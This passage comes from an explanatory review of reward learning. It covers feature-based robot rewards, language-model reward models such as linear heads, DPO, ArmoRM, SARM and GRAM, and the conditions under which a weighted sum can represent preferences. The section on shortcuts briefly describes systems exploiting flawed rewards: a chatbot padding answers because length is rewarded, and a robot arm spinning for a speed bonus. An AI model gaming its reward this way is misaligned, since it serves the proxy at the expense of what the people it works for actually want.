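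Most of the benefit came from knowing what people had attended to, rather than from better demonstrations. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations as equally informative about every feature, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they assumed in all three conditions that people had attended to the neglected feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

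The wording was also ambiguous. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before. Others kept the arm as far away as possible. The spread between people's average distances more than doubled, from 0.062 after a simple request to 0.137 after this wording. If a robot pooled these demonstrations, its variance test could indicate that people had neglected the feature they were concentrating on.

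### Choosing questions about the neglected feature

Collecting more demonstrations means more work for the person who had trouble teaching the feature. In the October follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had the robot ask for comparisons instead. The robot starts with its belief about each weight from the demonstrations, then revises it according to the diagnosis. The numbers below are illustrative, and each estimate is followed by a typical error.

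| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight suggested by the demonstrations | Belief before the first comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Well taught | −0.6 ± 0.1 | −0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Closeness to the laptop | Underspecified | +0.2 ± 0.1 | No value favoured |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | +0.3 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The laptop row shows why the robot discards part of what it learned. Careless demonstrations can leave it fairly sure of a wrong weight, which it would have to use its first questions to correct. For irrelevant features, the strength of the belief depends on ten judgements by GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 judges the apple irrelevant all ten times, the error is 0.1, as in the table, but it widens to about 0.13 if only six of the judgements are "irrelevant".

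The robot then chooses the comparison with the largest information gain, meaning the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent formula is

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction for each set of weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and for some pair of trips one predicts that the owner picks A 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If both sets predict 50%, the owner's answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is zero because the answer can't help the robot choose between the two sets. Because the edited belief is most uncertain about the laptop, the trips in the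 most informative pairs tend to differ in how close they come to it.

The robot can also tell the owner to focus on the laptop when comparing the trips. It then assumes that the other features don't influence the answer, so it sets their β to 0.

The simulations covered two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove, and 20 combinations of neglected features. Editing the belief improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning that started from the unedited demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Suppressing only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features accounted for much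 of the gain.

If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until new answers replace that estimate.

### What narrow attention leaves out

Directing simulated people's attention had mixed effects. With the standard starting belief, the score levelled off lower than it did without direction. With the edited belief and one neglected feature, the score rose quickly and then declined. Someone who looks only at the laptop can show that more distance is better, but not how much extra tilt they would accept to get it.

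As these answers accumulated, the estimated laptop weight kept growing. The method limits the list of weights to length 1, so the other weights had to shrink. If the laptop weight reaches −0.9, for example, the tilt weight can't exceed 0.44 in size, even if the demonstrations put it at 0.6. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again once the neglected feature is clear, but they have not yet tested when or how to do this.

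Instructions about what to attend to helped real people more than simulated people. Twelve participants each answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the edited belief, with an instruction, with both, and with neither. The edited belief and the instruction improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and the two together improved it most. Instructions may have helped less in the simulations because simulated people without them weighed every feature in every answer, which real people probably can't do. The instruction also made the comparisons easier and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants did not significantly prefer it, though, and one liked balancing the features without help.

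The robot received the correct diagnosis in every condition, and a simulated person supplied the flawed demonstrations. The study therefore shows how much a correct diagnosis helps, but it doesn't test how often a robot would reach one from real teaching. Both of the 2026 methods also need a list of candidate features. If nobody put the laptop on that list, the robot cannot measure variance for it or ask about it, and the only sign of the problem is that the other features explain the owner's behaviour badly.

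## Are language models' reward models already feature-based?

In these robot studies, someone had to list the features. Engineers who build a reward model for language don't need a list, because they start from a language model that has already learned thousands of features from text. The usual design computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features, with learned weights, so it has the form of a feature-based reward. But nobody chose or named the features, and training on comparisons can change them.

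### A weighted sum of 4,096 numbers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get coffee out of a laptop, and a reward model has to score the answer. The underlying language model reads the question and answer as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, at the last token. Normally a final layer would use this vector to predict the next token. In a reward model, a linear layer called the head takes its place. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, write the standard design as

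r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the vector and w the head's weights. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 features.

Training on comparisons usually adjusts the final layer's weights and the whole network beneath them together. The reward model therefore has the formula of a feature-based reward but is trained end to end, like a full-state reward. The formula alone is little reason to call a model feature-based, because most networks that output a score end in a linear layer. Even a network that maps joint positions to a reward computes a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's outputs.

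The important difference is that a language model's vectors already reflect much of a text's meaning before the first comparison, while a robot's reward network typically starts from random numbers and has to learn both its features and its weights from the comparisons. In a language model, "unplug it first" and "disconnect the power before anything else" therefore tend to have similar vectors and get similar scores. This resembles the separate feature-learning step that Bobu and colleagues gave their robot, except that the language model learns its features from ordinary text instead of from a teacher.

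If engineers freeze the network and train only the head, the features are fixed, so the √(*k*/*n*) bound for linear rewards then applies. Training the whole network on the comparisons can change the features too, and the bound no longer holds.

Scores are hard to explain because the features have no names. As with other features learned from comparisons, no single number has to represent politeness or accuracy. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, instead split the score by part of the network. Each of the 32 layers adds two contributions to the final vector, so the score is exactly the sum of one term per contribution and a starting value. In one comparison about helpfulness, the largest term, 5.60 points, came from the last layer. But replacing that layer's output with its output for the other answer hardly changed the score, while the same replacement in the first layer changed it by 30 points.

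Across all 64 contributions, the rank correlation between a contribution's size and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 in this model and −0.03 in a second one. Nadaf tested only three comparisons per model, but the likely explanation applies more widely. Later layers build on earlier ones, and several layers can carry the same information, so a large contribution to the sum may not have caused the preference.

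### What if the reward comes from token probabilities?

A language model can also act as a reward model without a head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training chatbots on comparisons, defines the reward through the probability of the answer itself:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a fixed scale. If training doubles an answer's probability, its reward is 0.69β.

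In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, with the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss. Only the formula for the reward differed, so this is close to a direct test of how a reward's form affects generalisation.

Their theory is easiest to follow when every answer is a single token. Suppose training compares "Yes" with "No", and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". To compute token probabilities, a language model keeps a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Training on the first pair changes only the lists for "Yes" and "No", because everything else cancels out of the difference between their rewards. The lists for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so the rewards for those two answers remain equal however long training lasts. Accuracy on unseen tokens is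 therefore 50%, counting a tie as half right. Giving each of 10,000 states its own value causes the same problem, because learning about one state reveals nothing about another.

A linear head applies one shared list of weights to every answer. After a small training step, the reward of an unseen answer changes in proportion to

h(unseen) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "Yes" and (−1, 1) for "No", so their difference is (3, 0). If "Sure" has the vector (1.5, 0), its dot product with the difference is 4.5, so its reward rises. If "Nope" has the vector (−1, 0.5), the dot product is −3, so its reward falls. One comparison helps to rank two words that never appeared in training, but only because the language model had already placed "Sure" near "Yes". Both results assume that the vectors stay fixed during training.

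The token-probability reward can do worse than chance on longer answers. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues tested this with four handwritten answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. The linear head and the token-probability reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head still ranked every pair correctly, while the token-probability reward ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

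They then trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on realistic data. To change the wording without changing the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers or translate them into French or Spanish. For models trained on mathematics, they used a second set of mathematical problems to vary the wording.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Token probabilities |
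|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | The same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | The same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General instructions and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head was more accurate than the token-probability reward in both tests of changed wording, though its accuracy also fell by almost nine points when the UltraFeedback answers were reworded. It had no general advantage on new subjects. After training on general instructions, it was ten points less accurate than the token-probability reward on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

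They also tested a rival explanation, that the token-probability reward does worse because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The token-probability reward was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, even though the model couldn't produce a single correct route.

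The form of the reward can therefore change what a model learns from the same data. But both networks were equally flexible and had all their parameters trained, so the experiment doesn't show the benefits or drawbacks of limiting a reward to a short list of features.

### Scores with names

One way to make the features readable is to train them on ratings of named attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze the network of an ordinary reward model and fitted 19 linear layers to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using eight data sets. These ratings contain information that comparisons discard, since two responses scored 5 and 1 and two responses scored 3 and 2 both become "the first is better".

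A second network, the gate, takes only the prompt as input and gives each attribute a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It might put most of the weight on helpfulness for a question about cleaning a laptop, and more on safety for one about mixing cleaning chemicals. The gate learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final score is still linear in the frozen vector, but its coefficients now change with the prompt and are limited to combinations of 19 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

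ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, while the reward model that supplied its network scored 83.6. ArmoRM made this large gain despite being restricted to 19 attributes, but it also learned from the ratings and from more comparisons, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the restriction.

The attributes' names are less reliable than the models' accuracy. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so a score called "helpfulness" partly measured length. People also disagree about what the names mean. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well one person's ratings matched other people's in HelpSteer2, a data set of attribute ratings. The reliability was 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, but 0.44 for verbosity and only 0.26 for coherence. Even a network that predicted coherence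 ratings accurately would be predicting something raters barely agree on.

Scoring attributes with a formula can be worse than having people rate them. In the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, people's stated priorities matched the weights in their ratings when other participants had judged the attributes (a coefficient of 0.85), but not when a program had measured the attributes from the text (0.00). A feature seems to need to be based on human judgements to justify a name like "helpful".

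Written criteria, or rubrics, are a more recent source of feature names. A rubric lists what to look for in an answer, and a language model can score the answer against it. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) derives a five-dimension rubric from preference data and trains five small readouts on a frozen model to reproduce two teachers' scores, which avoids running a separate judge for every answer. The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores, so a score of 4 on one dimension contributes 0.8.

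Anyone can check that arithmetic, but its weights are fixed in advance. A user who cares far more about accuracy than style gets the same average as everyone else, and there is no equivalent of ArmoRM's gate. Knowing exactly how much a score contributes also doesn't show whether the readout measures what the rubric describes.

### Features found in ordinary text

Researchers can look for readable features inside the language model instead of asking for ratings. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a vector accurately as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items respond to a recognisable subject or tone, so they are candidates for named features.

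In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM that scores answers using features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of a Llama model, taken at the end of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder and trained a weight for each feature on 80,000 comparisons. An answer's score is the sum of its active features, each multiplied by its weight.

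The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark.

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary linear head | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| SARM with a random layer in place of the autoencoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| SARM built from a smaller language model | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |

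SARM's readable features did not reduce its accuracy here, and it beat an ordinary reward model almost twice its size. The random layer had as many parameters as the autoencoder, so the 5.2-point loss suggests that the features learned from text helped. ArmoRM lost its earlier advantage over ordinary reward models once those models improved.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature after reading passages that activated it, but some of these passages suggest that the features are broader than their labels. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as ethical considerations. The passages that activated it included a warning never to request sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A mild joke about tourists in a bar activated the feature described as derogatory and offensive.

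*SparseRM* (2025), which also scores answers with autoencoder features, has a similar problem. It selected ten features to separate truthful from untruthful answers, and only four directly concern whether a statement is correct. The others include one for concluding remarks and one for jokes and pranks. These may be spurious features, which predict truthfulness in the test data without having anything to do with it.

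Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores barely moved. This shows that the feature was active mainly where it should be. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the model, because they tested only one of thousands of features, and changing a feature's weight in a sum necessarily changes the score wherever that feature is active.

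### Length, flattery and other shortcuts

Text also has spurious features, such as length. If raters tend to choose longer answers because those answers often contain more information, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A chatbot trained on that reward then pads its answers, just as the robot with a small bonus for joint speed learned to spin.

When an attribute has a name, a designer can correct for it directly. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores:

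corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own multiple λ, chosen to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If the helpfulness score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra point of verbosity, a λ of about 0.5 means a long answer no longer gains from its length alone. The subtraction is necessary because the gate can't give verbosity a negative weight.

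Ordinary reward models need a correction during training to reduce their reliance on shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method called PRISM, which is unrelated to the data set of the same name. It measures several possible shortcuts in each answer, using simple rules for character count and word variety, and GPT-4o ratings from 0 to 10 for qualities such as flattery. PRISM then adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each shortcut. The other requires a slightly larger difference in reward when two answers are alike in length, tone and so on, because shortcuts can't explain the choice in those pairs.

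After training, the reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Accuracy improved less. PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, against 84.7 for an ordinary reward model and 87.0 for the best rival method. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, its average of 71.0% was the highest of the models compared, but on the hardest level it scored 46.9%, while another model reached 53.0%. An accuracy below 50% on pairs suggests that something still systematically biased the reward, despite its near-zero overall correlation with the measured shortcuts.

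Both corrections also assume that the designer knows what counts as a shortcut. Some people want more detail, and for them length is a real feature. Ye and colleagues even included helpfulness, which most raters presumably care about, among the attributes they had GPT-4o rate. When length and quality rise together, comparisons can't show whether length is a shortcut, so the designer has to decide.

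Sparse autoencoders make it possible to correct a trained reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of answers that differ only in formatting or style, finds the autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to features that change when somebody rewords an answer without changing its meaning. To construct the pairs, someone must still decide which differences should not matter.

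### Learning from answers nobody has judged

More training without labels might improve pretrained features further. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a two-stage method. In the first stage, a language model learns to write two different answers to a prompt, without being told which is better. In the second stage, the model sees the prompt with both answers and learns from people's choices to output "A" or "B".

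GRAM has no separate head, but it is closer to a reward model with one than to DPO's token-probability reward. It uses the probability of the letter "A" or "B", not of the answer's own words. The log-odds of "A" over "B" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last vector, which represents both answers. Razin and colleagues found that a related design, which asks whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes", generalises much like a linear head.

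Wang, Gan and colleagues trained all the models below from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 labelled comparisons. GRAM's first training stage also used those pairs without their labels. "Smoothing" means training towards a probability of 90% for the preferred letter instead of 100%. GRAM also uses smoothing.

| Method | Same kind of data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
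| Linear head | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Letters "A" and "B" | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Letters, with smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

The linear head did better than the plain letter method on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. Adding the first stage to the letter method with smoothing raised its RewardBench score by 4.4 points. This gain required only an extra task on the same answers, with no new human judgements or text.

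Unlabelled answers helped most when people had supplied few labels. With 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, a reward model without the first stage was 56.5% accurate. A first stage on 100,000 pairs without summaries raised this to 67.4%, and one on summaries alone raised it to 74.7%. After both full stages, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy with 3,000 summary comparisons, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. These results support learning features before preferences, which can work even when the features aren't readable.

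GRAM's reward was also more reliable for choosing among many answers. With the other reward models, the quality of the chosen answer began to fall once there were more than about 50 to choose from, as measured by a separate reward model trained on other data. GRAM largely avoided this decline.

### Four answers and four requests

Most of these benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust when the request changes. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the question, each making a different answer the best choice. One question about armed robbery, for example, became a request for a precise legal definition in one version and for an explanation for teenagers in another.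 Each version also came in two paraphrases.

A reward that ignored the request would always put the same answer first, and that answer would be right for one request in four. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of requests where the right answer scores highest, so this reward would get 25%. Its accuracy on pairs would be 50%. Zhou and Li also measured consistency, which is how often all three wordings of a request gave the same ranking of the four answers.

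| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a linear head | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to score each answer | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The highest best-of-four accuracy among 24 reward models was 49.27%. A linear head on an eight-billion-parameter model came within 0.11 points of that and was far more consistent than the prompted model, which had 235 billion parameters. Consistency is valuable only together with accuracy, since a reward that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent. Zhou and Li also compared two versions of the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The version with a linear head chose the best of four 39.3% of the time and the DPO version 31.1%, which agrees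 with the theory of Razin and colleagues.

The low scores don't prove that reward models would do badly with real users' requests. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and the answers differ only in style. The prompted models were also older open ones, so a current frontier model might do considerably better. But the benchmark is easier than real personalisation in one respect, because each request describes the preference to follow, so the reward model doesn't need to infer it from a user's earlier choices.

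Part of the difficulty is that a linear head has the same weights for every request. A feature for formality can't help with both the lawyer and the teenagers, because its weight is either positive or negative. The network beneath the head has to compute a different feature, such as how well the answer's formality suits the request. ArmoRM's gate handles part of this by changing the weights with the prompt, and personal weights handle part of it by differing between raters. RMGAP did not include ArmoRM, SARM or GRAM, so it is unknown whether readable features or unlabelled training would help.

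Hong, Tang and Wang change the vector instead of the weights. Their reward model reads several example comparisons before it scores a new pair, so the same answer can get different vectors depending on the preferences in those examples. The head outputs two numbers for each answer, one for its quality and one for how much evidence supports that judgement. During training, a penalty keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, and weakens as the number of examples grows. Giving the model more examples raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8% without further training.

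## When is a more flexible reward the better choice?

A robot's reward, like a reward model for language, can work without anyone listing its features. This is useful when designers fail to foresee a feature that matters. Mehta and Losey gave up predefined features for this reason. They use the example of a robot arm attaching a leg to a chair, and argue that users shouldn't have to engineer a feature for the leg's angle or for whatever the next task requires. Similarly, a network that receives the position of the coffee arm owner's notebook could learn to protect the notebook without a predefined feature for it.

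How much people care about one feature can also depend on another. Tilting a cup spills coffee if the cup is full but does no harm if it is empty, so the penalty for tilting depends on how full the cup is. A neural network can represent this dependence even if no designer thought of it.

Plentiful and varied data can also partly replace built-in guidance. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, when the input was the state, training on four tasks instead of two provided most of the benefit of stated reasons. But full-state rewards can also fail, as with the accurate predictor that taught an arm to spin. A designer therefore needs to know when a sum of features is good enough.

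### When can a sum represent what someone wants?

Economists and decision analysts studied this question long before anyone trained a reward on comparisons. Their main condition is preferential independence, which Keeney (1976) defines in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that set does not depend on the values at which the others are fixed.

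This often holds for one attribute at a time. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) calls it a natural assumption in many domains, but notes that it is more demanding for groups of attributes, because trade-offs within the group must also stay the same. Suppose a unit of tilt lowers the owner's reward by 2 when the cup is full and by 0.5 when it is nearly empty, while a unit of closeness to the laptop always lowers it by 1. Less tilt is always better, so tilt passes the test alone. But the owner would accept a unit of closeness to avoid a unit of tilt only when the cup is full, so the pair fails.

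Debreu (1959) showed in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* that, when preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter, a sum over attributes can represent a person's ranking if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. With only two attributes, the theorem needs a further condition. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) made such conditions part of practical decision analysis in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

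The sum in this theorem is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, where each attribute has its own curve. A weighted sum is stricter because it requires every curve to be a straight line. Engineers usually work around this restriction by building the curve into the feature, as with the laptop feature that falls to zero at 30 centimetres.

Preferential independence covers only outcomes that are certain. A robot often has to choose between actions with uncertain results, and a reward that sums over attributes then requires additive independence. Fishburn (1965) introduced this kind of condition in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. Additive independence requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute the same probabilities, however the attributes are combined.

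Bacchus and Grove (2013) show the difference with an example in *Graphical models for preference and utility*. Someone values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy only at 2, wealthy only at 1, and neither at 0. Giving 2 points for health and 1 for wealth ranks these four outcomes correctly. But suppose the person is offered two gambles, one that gives each outcome a probability of one quarter and another that gives an even chance of both or neither. The person's actual values average 2 for the first gamble and 2.5 for the second. The points average 1.5 for both, and any other sum of points for health and wealth would also give the gambles equal averages, because health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both gambles.

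Rewards learned with the Bradley-Terry model must meet the stricter test even without gambles, because the model links the size of a reward difference to how often people choose each option. The model predicts that the person in the example will choose wealth 95% of the time when healthy, since it adds 3, but only 73% of the time when unhealthy, since it adds 1. A sum predicts the same percentage in both cases. The sizes of rewards also matter when they are added up along a trajectory, so ranking single states correctly isn't enough.

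### Tilt matters only when the cup is full

Suppose each unit of tilt lowers the owner's reward by 2 when the cup is full and by nothing when it is empty. The owner compares a level trip with one that has a total tilt of 1, and the cup is equally full on both trips. The weight on fullness then cancels out, which leaves a weighted sum with a single tilt weight to fit both full and empty cups. If half the comparisons involve full cups, the best-fitting weight is about −0.8.

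| Cup | Owner picks the level trip | Weighted sum of tilt and fullness | With tilt × fullness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| Empty | 50% | 69% | 50% |

The mistake also changes what the arm does. Suppose it can take a level route with a penalty of 1 for the extra time, or a quick route with a tilt total of 1. The owner would choose the level route for a full cup, because the penalty for spilling is 2. The fitted reward puts that penalty at 0.8, so the arm takes the quick route and spills the coffee.

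The last column shows the fix, which is to add a feature equal to tilt multiplied by fullness. Fullness is 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one. With a weight of −2 on this product and 0 on tilt and fullness, the reward fits both cases exactly. The reward is still a weighted sum, so the √(*k*/*n*) bound still applies, and going from two features to three requires about 1.5 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The comparisons must also include both kinds of cup. If every training cup is full, tilt and the product are identical, and the data can't determine how to divide the −2 between them.

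The number of comparisons needed grows quickly if the designer doesn't know which features interact. Ten features have 45 possible pairs, so including every pair gives 55 weights and takes about 5.5 times as many comparisons as the original ten. Including every possible combination gives 1,023 weights, which takes about a hundred times as many. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) calls the task of assessing that many constants "quite daunting". If only a few interactions matter, the penalty on weight size that Yao and colleagues studied can eliminate many of the extra comparisons.

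Knowing which features interact also helps. Bacchus and Grove prove that if two groups of features are additively independent whenever a third group is fixed, the utility is the sum of a function of the first and third groups and a function of the second and third. For example, suppose fullness changes the importance of nine other yes-or-no features, but those nine don't interact with one another. Nine tables of four entries each, or 36 numbers in total, can then replace one table of 1,024. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) traces the general form, a sum over overlapping groups of features, to work by Fishburn in 1967.

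A small network that takes tilt and fullness as inputs could learn their product without anyone adding it as a feature. The network has more parameters to fit, and it also needs comparisons that include full and empty cups. Neither approach works if the robot can't measure fullness. Full-state rewards have the same limit, because they can't distinguish a full cup from an empty one if the state leaves out the amount of coffee.

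### Learning without a feature list

Mehta and Losey's method turns demonstrations, corrections and preferences into comparisons, then trains three networks on them with the Bradley-Terry loss and averages the networks' scores. For a demonstration, it adds smooth random bends to the person's path and assumes that the person prefers the original to each bent version. One demonstration therefore produces many comparisons, though they are informative only if the demonstration was close to the best path. The method can also have the person compare pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagree. A standard optimiser then plans the robot's path, so the robot avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning near people.

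In one set of tests, Mehta and Losey compared their network with two feature-based methods. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying close to a table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Coactive learning, the first feature-based method, adjusts the weights of programmed features. The second, Feature Expansive Reward Learning from Bobu and colleagues, first received ten feature traces for each missing feature. Every method also received one demonstration and 19 corrections. The table compares the network's final trips with those of the other two methods.

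| Features the robot had | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Similar to both | Similar to Coactive, worse than Feature Expansive | Worse than both |
| Distance to the goal only | Similar to Coactive, better than Feature Expansive | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

On the cup task, the network did worse than both feature-based methods when every feature was known, even though it received those features as inputs along with the state. Supplying good features as inputs is therefore not equivalent to restricting the reward to them, because the network still has to learn to ignore the rest of its input.

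A second test used 500 simulated people whose rewards were random weighted sums of three features. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A method given all three features did better than the network, which was given none. When Mehta and Losey removed one feature, the feature-based method got worse as it received more answers, because it fit them with only the remaining two. The network then did better than the feature-based method.

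These results seem to contradict those of Bobu and colleagues, whose taught features produced more accurate rewards than a network did. Each group's method won in its own comparison, but the two networks learned differently. Bobu and colleagues' network had to match whole demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's could compare each input with many slightly different paths. Some of the apparent weakness of flexible rewards may therefore come from how researchers trained them. Taught features can also be poor, as the mixed results with beginners showed. Mehta and Losey used simulated teachers, which made the inputs easier to control, but their tests don't show how well either kind of reward would handle interacting concerns, because the rewards they specify are simple sums.

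### Decision trees as a middle way

A decision tree computes a reward by applying a series of tests to the state. For the coffee arm, the first test might be whether the cup is full. If the cup is empty, the reward is 0. If it is full, the tree then checks the tilt, and the reward is −2 if the tilt exceeds 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The tree represents the interaction between fullness and tilt directly and is easy to read, but it turns gradual changes into steps.

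Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tested such trees in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method first estimates a score for each flight from the comparisons. It then adds to the tree the questions that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted preferences, and removes those that contribute little. Each final branch gets the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. The finished trees had roughly 20 branches.

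In each of three tasks, a simulated expert made 1,000 error-free comparisons among 200 flights. The table shows how much performance an agent lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the loss from flying at random. Negative numbers mean the agent performed slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one.

| Task | True reward | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
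| Follow another jet | Weighted sum of three features | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase another jet | Includes a target distance and a minimum altitude | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | Many terms and several thresholds | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees did worse than the networks on every task, but the gap narrowed as the true reward became less like a simple sum. Bewley and colleagues suggest this may be a trend, but three tasks are too few to establish it. In two of the tasks, the trees predicted the expert's preferences more accurately than the networks but still led to worse flying. Engineers chose the 30 features that both models used, so the results compare two ways of combining features and don't test a full-state reward.

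In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained decision trees without hand-written features. Each question in a tree is a small learned function of the raw input, which can be an image. The function sends the input left or right with some probability, so training can adjust the whole tree with the Bradley-Terry loss.

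One of Kalra and Brown's tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart without letting the cart leave its track. In the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart could reach the edge, so the comparisons gave little evidence about the cart's position. The learned tree used almost nothing but the pole's angle. Kalra and Brown could see this fault by reading the tree before they trained any agent, but being able to read the tree did not prevent it. From the usual starting position, agents trained on the trees averaged at least 191 out of 200, and agents trained on a network averaged 156. When the cart started near the edge, the averages fell to about 8 for the trees and 21 for the network, compared with 172 for agents that used the true reward.

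The trees fell further behind on video games. In Breakout, the average over the middle half of the runs was 29 for the best tree and 49 for a network, and in Beam Rider the averages were 95 and 255. The best trees averaged the rewards of all their branches, which makes a score harder to trace than if it came from a single path. Even a tree with four levels of questions, trained on images of the digits 0 to 9, was hard to interpret.

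### When raters disagree

Richer features let a reward fit a single owner's choices more closely. When the data come from many raters, some of the prediction error comes from disagreement among them, which no single score can fit. Dong and colleagues showed in June 2026 how to separate this error from the error due to missing information.

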